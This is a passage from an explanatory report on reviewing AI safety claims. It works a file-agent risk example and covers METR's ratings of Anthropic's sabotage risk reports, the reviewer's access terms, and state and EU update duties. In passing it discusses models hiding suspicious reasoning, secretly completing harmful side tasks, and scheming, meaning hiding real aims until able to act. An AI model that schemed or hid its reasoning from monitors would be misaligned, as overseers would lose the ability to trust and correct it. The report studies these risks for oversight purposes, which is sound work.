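By the rule of three, 30,000 clean tests support a limit of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, which is ten times weaker than the claim. The company also invented the test folders itself, and the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that they don't resemble real ones. Adding this to the 5% from sampling luck gives a total doubt of 15%. This is slightly cautious, but it works whether or not the two doubts are independent.

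The reviewer then looks for a back-up claim. Before the agent changes a file, the company's storage system makes a copy that the agent can't reach. Records of millions of restorations show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fail. So even an agent that damaged files in every task would destroy data in at most about 1 task in 1,000. This evidence is about the storage system, so it still holds if the tests of the agent were misleading. With the discount formula from earlier, the bound is

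(0.85 × 1/10,000) + (0.15 × 1/1,000) = 2.35 in 10,000

That is 2,350 errors a year, more than 23 times what the company claimed. About 850 of them come from the 1 in 10,000 limit, 500 from sampling luck and 1,000 from the doubt about the folders. The 500 is probably too high, because an agent with a failure rate near 1 in 1,000 would almost never pass 30,000 representative tests. The company would therefore gain most by repeating the tests on copies of real customers' folders.

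The reviewer can't accept the claim as it stands. The evidence supports a narrower claim of 2.35 errors in 10,000 tasks, but few customers would accept 2,350 losses a year. A first stage of 100,000 tasks risks only about 24 errors. That figure is an average of two cases. The company should expect at most about 10 errors if the limit of 1 in 10,000 is correct, and as many as 100 if it is wrong, so it should be ready to deal with 100. If the files were hospital records, even 24 errors might be too many, and the reviewer should reject the first stage too.

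About 300,000 representative tasks completed without an error would support the original claim with 95% confidence. The first stage supplies 100,000 of them if it has no errors. But an agent that fails on exactly 1 task in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without an error. An agent that fails a tenth as often as the company claims has a 74% chance. A single error therefore wouldn't show that the claim is false, but it would raise the number of tasks needed to about 474,000. The reviewer should say so in advance to avoid arguments later.

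### METR's separate ratings

A single word such as "accept" doesn't tell readers whether the reviewer found the argument convincing or believed the conclusion for other reasons. In its May 2026 review, for example, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. METR had already developed a way to express this in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage. METR rated each major claim separately on three questions:

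- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and does the developer express the right amount of confidence in it?
- Adequacy of information: is the evidence clear, or could the developer easily settle an ambiguity by sharing more?
- Agreement: does METR believe the claim, whether because of the report or because of other evidence?

METR also graded each issue it found. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim but does not change the main conclusion. A critical issue would probably change that conclusion. The ratings for rigour and information depend on the worst issue METR found, as these examples show.

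| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical issue | Non-critical issue | Agree |
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| The argument also covers Opus 4.1 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |

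An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic then revised its report and answered some points in conversation, and the final version of the review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues. Some of these were new, so Anthropic had resolved more issues than the difference between the totals.

METR asked Anthropic whether training might have taught the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on this reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

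In March 2026, METR published separate reviews of two drafts of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Two significant and six minor issues disappeared between the first review and the second. A drop like this shows that the argument has improved, but not that the model has become safer, since Anthropic was revising a report about a model already in use. METR published both reviews because readers of the final report can't tell which faults the developer had missed. It recommends using the review of the earlier draft, which assesses the report as METR first received it.

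In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the later draft, METR agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible, though it finds significant issues with the rigour of the argument. It only "mostly" agrees that the conclusion extends to later models, partly because Anthropic had dropped the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. METR wanted that condition restored.

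METR adds that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is legitimate evidence, but the discovery of a single incident can overturn it. Anthropic did not discover the January intrusion described earlier until August, although that intrusion happened in a test rather than in public use. An evaluator whose verdict relies on the absence of known incidents should therefore state how thoroughly anyone has looked for them.

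### What reviewers could see and publish

A verdict's value also depends on what evidence the reviewers saw and whether they could publish what they thought. METR's terms with Anthropic changed considerably within about a year.

| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic changed or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to a checklist, interview with one employee | Check for confidential information | Nothing |
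| March 2026 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
| October 2026 | Full report only | Redaction and a veto | No redactions, but METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback |
| November 2026 | Full report and extensive non-public data | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Most of the key evidence in METR's accompanying study |

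In March, METR downgraded or dropped several issues because of what Anthropic told it privately. For example, Anthropic's automated search for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of tasks. Anthropic told METR that people had looked over those tasks, so METR reduced the issue from significant to minor. Another private disclosure counted against Anthropic, which admitted methodological problems in its test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a harmful side task. The model had probably done worse than reported, which was reassuring, but METR became slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in other experiments. METR labelled the issues that private answers had settled, so readers know which judgements they cannot check.

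The review by Jurkovic and colleagues appeared on October 20, 2026, but followed the older terms. They call it relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish but can still require them to remove some sensitive information.

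In the November reviews, for example, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about it.

Better access doesn't make a reviewer independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

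Money seems a smaller concern, since METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic probably didn't welcome, such as its view that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR can describe a problem but can't stop a release. A company that disliked METR's findings could also end the arrangement.

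Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, so even a well-placed reviewer has to rely heavily on judgement. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public. A reviewer can help by publishing the calculation, the assumptions and instructions for repeating the tests, so that readers who put the doubt at 30% instead of 15% can work out their own answer.

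### The verdict on the file agent

The reviewer in the example rejects the claim for a full year but accepts a first stage.

| Part of the verdict | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4 of the agent destroys data in at most 1 task in 100,000, over 10 million tasks a year. |
| Decision | The reviewer rejects this claim for now but accepts a first stage of 100,000 tasks. |
| Basis | Version 4 completed 30,000 tests by November 20, 2026, without destroying data. The reviewer applies 15% doubt and a back-up limit of 1 in 1,000. |
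| Expected harm | The first stage should cause no more than about 24 errors on average, or about 100 if the tests were misleading. |
| Rigour | Significant issue: the tests support a limit ten times weaker than the claim. |
| Information | Significant issue: the company has supplied no data on how its test folders compare with customers' folders. |
| Agreement | Uncertain about 1 in 100,000. |
| Access | The reviewer saw the full test log and the storage records. The company could remove trade secrets but could not block publication, and it removed nothing. |
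| Conditions | The storage system copies every file before the agent changes it. Software compares the files before and after each task, and staff investigate every unexplained loss. |
| Expiry | The verdict lapses after 100,000 tasks or on March 31, 2027, whichever comes first. |
| After expiry | The agent may suggest changes to files but may not make them until a new verdict allows it. |

The first stage needs both a task limit and an end date. At the expected rate of use, the agent would complete 100,000 tasks in less than four days, before most customers could notice a missing file. The company therefore has to start with a small group of customers and spread the tasks over the three months. The stage also needs an end date because customers' files and habits will change even if the agent handles very few tasks.

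The verdict should also lapse early if something undermines its basis. Anthropic's list of changes that would invalidate its pilot report is a good model for this, because each item names a change that somebody can observe. For the file agent, the company must stop the first stage and tell the reviewer if:

- the agent destroys any customer's data;
- the company changes the model, its instructions or its tools;
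- the agent gains access to the stored copies, or the company replaces the storage system;
- any kind of task becomes more than twice as common as it was in the tests;
- someone finds that the software missed a loss, whether real or planted.

The response depends on which of these happens. After a data loss, the company should find the cause before anyone decides whether to continue. If the model changes, the 30,000 tests are evidence about a different agent, so the company has to repeat them or make a continuity argument. If the storage system changes, the company has to justify the back-up limit again. Without any back-up, the bound would rise from 2.35 in 10,000 to about 15 in 100.

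The verdict gives the date of the evidence because publication can come much later. METR's report on risks inside four AI companies covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, but didn't come out until May 19. Anyone going by the publication date would have thought the assessment was two months more recent than it was.

### Legal duties to update

Some AI developers also have legal duties to revise their assessments. In the European Union, the most detailed rules are in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice described earlier. Under the 2025 text, a developer that signs the code sends the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model before release. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, much like the list of triggers for the file agent.

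The developer must update this report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include a serious incident, a change in the model's abilities or uses, and new doubts about whether its tests were valid. If a planned change to the model requires an update, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip a six-month update if, for example, the model has not changed or the developer will release a more capable one within a month. The full reports go to the AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

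California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure when a model is released. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Large developers must also review their general safety framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models.

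The Californian act does not expressly require a developer to correct a model's published assessment just because its evidence is outdated. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that kept repeating a claim it knew to be outdated could be breaking the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to review their safety frameworks every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither state sets an expiry date for a particular model's assessment. Legislators and the Commission can amend all these rules, so a reviewer should check the current text before citing a duty in a verdict.

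The rules concern the most capable models and the most severe risks, so a company that builds a file agent on someone else's model will usually fall outside them. The customer can instead write the verdict's expiry date and triggers into the contract, and require the company to turn off the agent's access to files when the verdict lapses.

### When the developer cannot make a strong case

The file agent is an easy example because its errors can be counted and the company can restore most files. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that companies would probably fail to make high-assurance safety cases for systems that outperform top human experts. Such a case is a thorough, auditable argument that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. He suggested a total risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime as a possible standard. He put the chance that companies would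 succeed at under 20% if they built such systems within four years.

Part of his reason is that developers would have to protect their models against theft by the most capable states, which he thought no AI company was likely to achieve in that time. They would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them. Greenblatt thought that even if all the evidence were favourable, he might still see a 3% chance of scheming. If scheming would lead to catastrophe, the developer would need another argument strong enough to cut the risk by a factor of about 12. Monitoring and restricting the model might help, but he thought there was about a one in four chance that these measures couldn't achieve even a fourfold reduction at a tolerable cost.

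He also did not expect a company to stop work until it had such a case, because that could take years and would destroy its position in the industry. He thought a company notably more responsible than its rivals probably should not stop, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from others.

His percentages are personal estimates, and they depend heavily on how likely he thought scheming was before any tests. Since then, companies have been more willing to slow down than his argument might suggest. OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some training to improve safety. But these delays are much shorter than the many-year pause Greenblatt thought a high-assurance case might require, so they don't show that a company would accept a pause that long.

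If a developer can't make a high-assurance case, the reviewer should reject the claim rather than lower the standard to fit the evidence. The developer may go ahead anyway, so the reviewer should also estimate the risk as a range and say which precautions would reduce it most. Greenblatt considers risk analysis more useful than a safety case when development would continue anyway. The board or regulator can then see that the company is accepting a risk it has not shown to be low.

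Greenblatt also worries about tests that would support a safety case if they went well but would change nothing if they went badly. A reviewer can find these by asking the developer, before each test, to write down which results would make it delay a release, restrict the model or warn the public. If no result would lead to any of these, the reviewer should ask for a different test, preferably one that could give outsiders clear evidence of danger.
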